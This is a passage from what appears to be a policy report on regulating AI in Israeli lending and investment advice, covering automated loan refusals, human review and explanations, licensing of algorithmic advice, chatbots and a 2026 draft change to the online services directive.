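| The model approves | Usually unnecessary | Usually only control of the whole system | Yes |
| An officer decides with the model's help | The officer should be able to give reasons | The officer decides | Yes, if the model's effect is material |

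An automatic refusal with no appeal is the hardest to defend, because the model alone makes an important decision that harms the applicant. The bank would need strong alternatives to compensate, and close control of results would not help this applicant find a mistake in her file. Banks must also consider the banking supervisor's binding directive on model risk, published in August 2024. It covers AI models and emphasises explaining their results and preserving people's rights to information and to contest the outcome.

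Human review on request helps, but it does not automatically replace human involvement before the refusal. The bank should combine it with another safeguard, most obviously a partial explanation of the refusal. If the applicant learns that late electricity bills counted against her, she can show the reviewer that the bills were for a flat she had already left.

One commenter pointed out that approving a loan can also hurt a customer, for example if she cannot afford it. The team responded by giving more weight to a decision's importance and risk, although its summary still treats favourable decisions more lightly. If the model approves a loan at an unusually high interest rate, the bank should treat the rate as a decision that may need explaining. The team's own electricity example concerns the price of credit.

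When an officer makes the decision, the bank should check that the officer is actually deciding. It can have officers assess a sample of applications before they see the model's recommendation. This is a better check than measuring how often officers follow the model, since they might almost always follow it just because it is good. If officers can't justify their decisions without pointing to the model's score, the bank should apply the stricter expectations for automatic decisions.

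The team expected this assisted form to remain the norm in the near term, because Israeli banks were cautious and already had working statistical models. But the Bank of Israel expects banks to expand their use of AI in the coming years, so they should design appeals and explanations before they automate refusals.

### Investment advice and portfolio management

Investment firms already have binding rules on many of these points. An adviser recommends investments and the client decides whether to buy them, while a portfolio manager decides on the client's behalf. Both need a licence under a 1995 law written with human professionals in mind.

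Around 2014, unlicensed firms began offering the Israeli public "robotic trading". Some argued that the law didn't cover them because a computer, not a person, exercised discretion over the investments. The Israel Securities Authority and the courts rejected this argument. In a 2019 case against USG Capital, the court reasoned that the discretion must belong either to the client or to the company that supplied the software, since otherwise nobody would be responsible.

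The authority also wanted licensed firms to be able to use technology, and in 2016 it issued a directive on online services. This covers three stages:

1. The firm finds out what the client needs and signs an agreement.
2. It sets an investment policy and a level of risk.
3. It provides the continuing service, which means recommendations from an adviser or investment decisions from a portfolio manager.

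A firm can automate any of these stages and leave the others to people. It must understand the technology and have controls to detect failures. A company must also appoint a licensed individual who understands the method behind the algorithm well enough to judge whether it works as expected. The firm must explain the service, its risks and its method to clients, but need not reveal trade secrets. For instance, it could explain that the algorithm relies on the client's answers to a questionnaire, so careless answers may lead to unsuitable investments. Clients must be able to reach a person during set hours, and a person must step in if a client wants to depart from the policy the system chose.

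Firms have mainly automated the early stages, with online questionnaires and chatbots. The team found few that leave recommendations or investment decisions entirely to AI. It would like to see more automation, because fewer people are getting professional advice. Accounts receiving advice at banks fell from 453,000 in 2018 to 323,000 at the end of 2023, while their average value rose from 656,000 shekels to more than a million. Cheaper automated advice could help people with smaller savings. But the team found no clear regulatory barrier to it, so changing the rules may not increase supply much. The team also suggests working directly with firms and publishing a practical guide.

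The team proposes adding a chapter on AI to the directive and clarifying how the responsible licensee should check a system's output. The authority should also consider rules for internal systems that clients never see, and for conflicts of interest, such as software that encourages trades because they earn the firm commissions.

Chatbots need separate attention because the directive does not mention them. Older chatbots pick from prepared answers, but those built on language models compose their own, which makes it harder to set firm limits on what they tell clients. They can also win a client's trust by seeming to show emotion. The team suggests examining how firms train chatbots and control their content, whether chatbots should handle disputes, and how easily clients can reach a person.

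It is less clear how the law applies to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will discuss investments with anyone who asks. The team thinks the answer may depend on the range of subjects the system covers, whether users pay, and who gives them access. It recommends considering whether to clarify when giving access would be unlawful, and warning the public about the models' limits. A local firm that offers clients such a model as an investment tool may need a licence. The authority has already taken the view that trading platforms need a licence to give clients algorithmic trading software unless they meet strict conditions, including not promoting the software and having no ties to its maker.

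Comments on the interim version led to no changes in this chapter. The authority has since proposed changing the directive, but on a different point. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel Securities Authority Proposes Regulatory Relief to Licensees Providing Digital Investment Advice* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a January 2026 draft on services that send clients a stream of trading recommendations. Under the existing clause 30, a firm could let clients carry out these trades directly through the service only if clients could choose between at least two providers. The draft would allow a single provider, even the firm itself or a related company. The authority took comments until 4 February 2026, so firms should check which version of clause 30 is in force before relying on the change.

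The draft would make such services easier to build, since connecting to several providers is expensive. But it could also worsen the conflict of interest that worries the team, because a firm that both recommends and carries out trades may earn more when its clients trade more. The firm's professional duties would still apply, but the authority should also require it to tell clients, before they trade, what it or a related company stands to earn.
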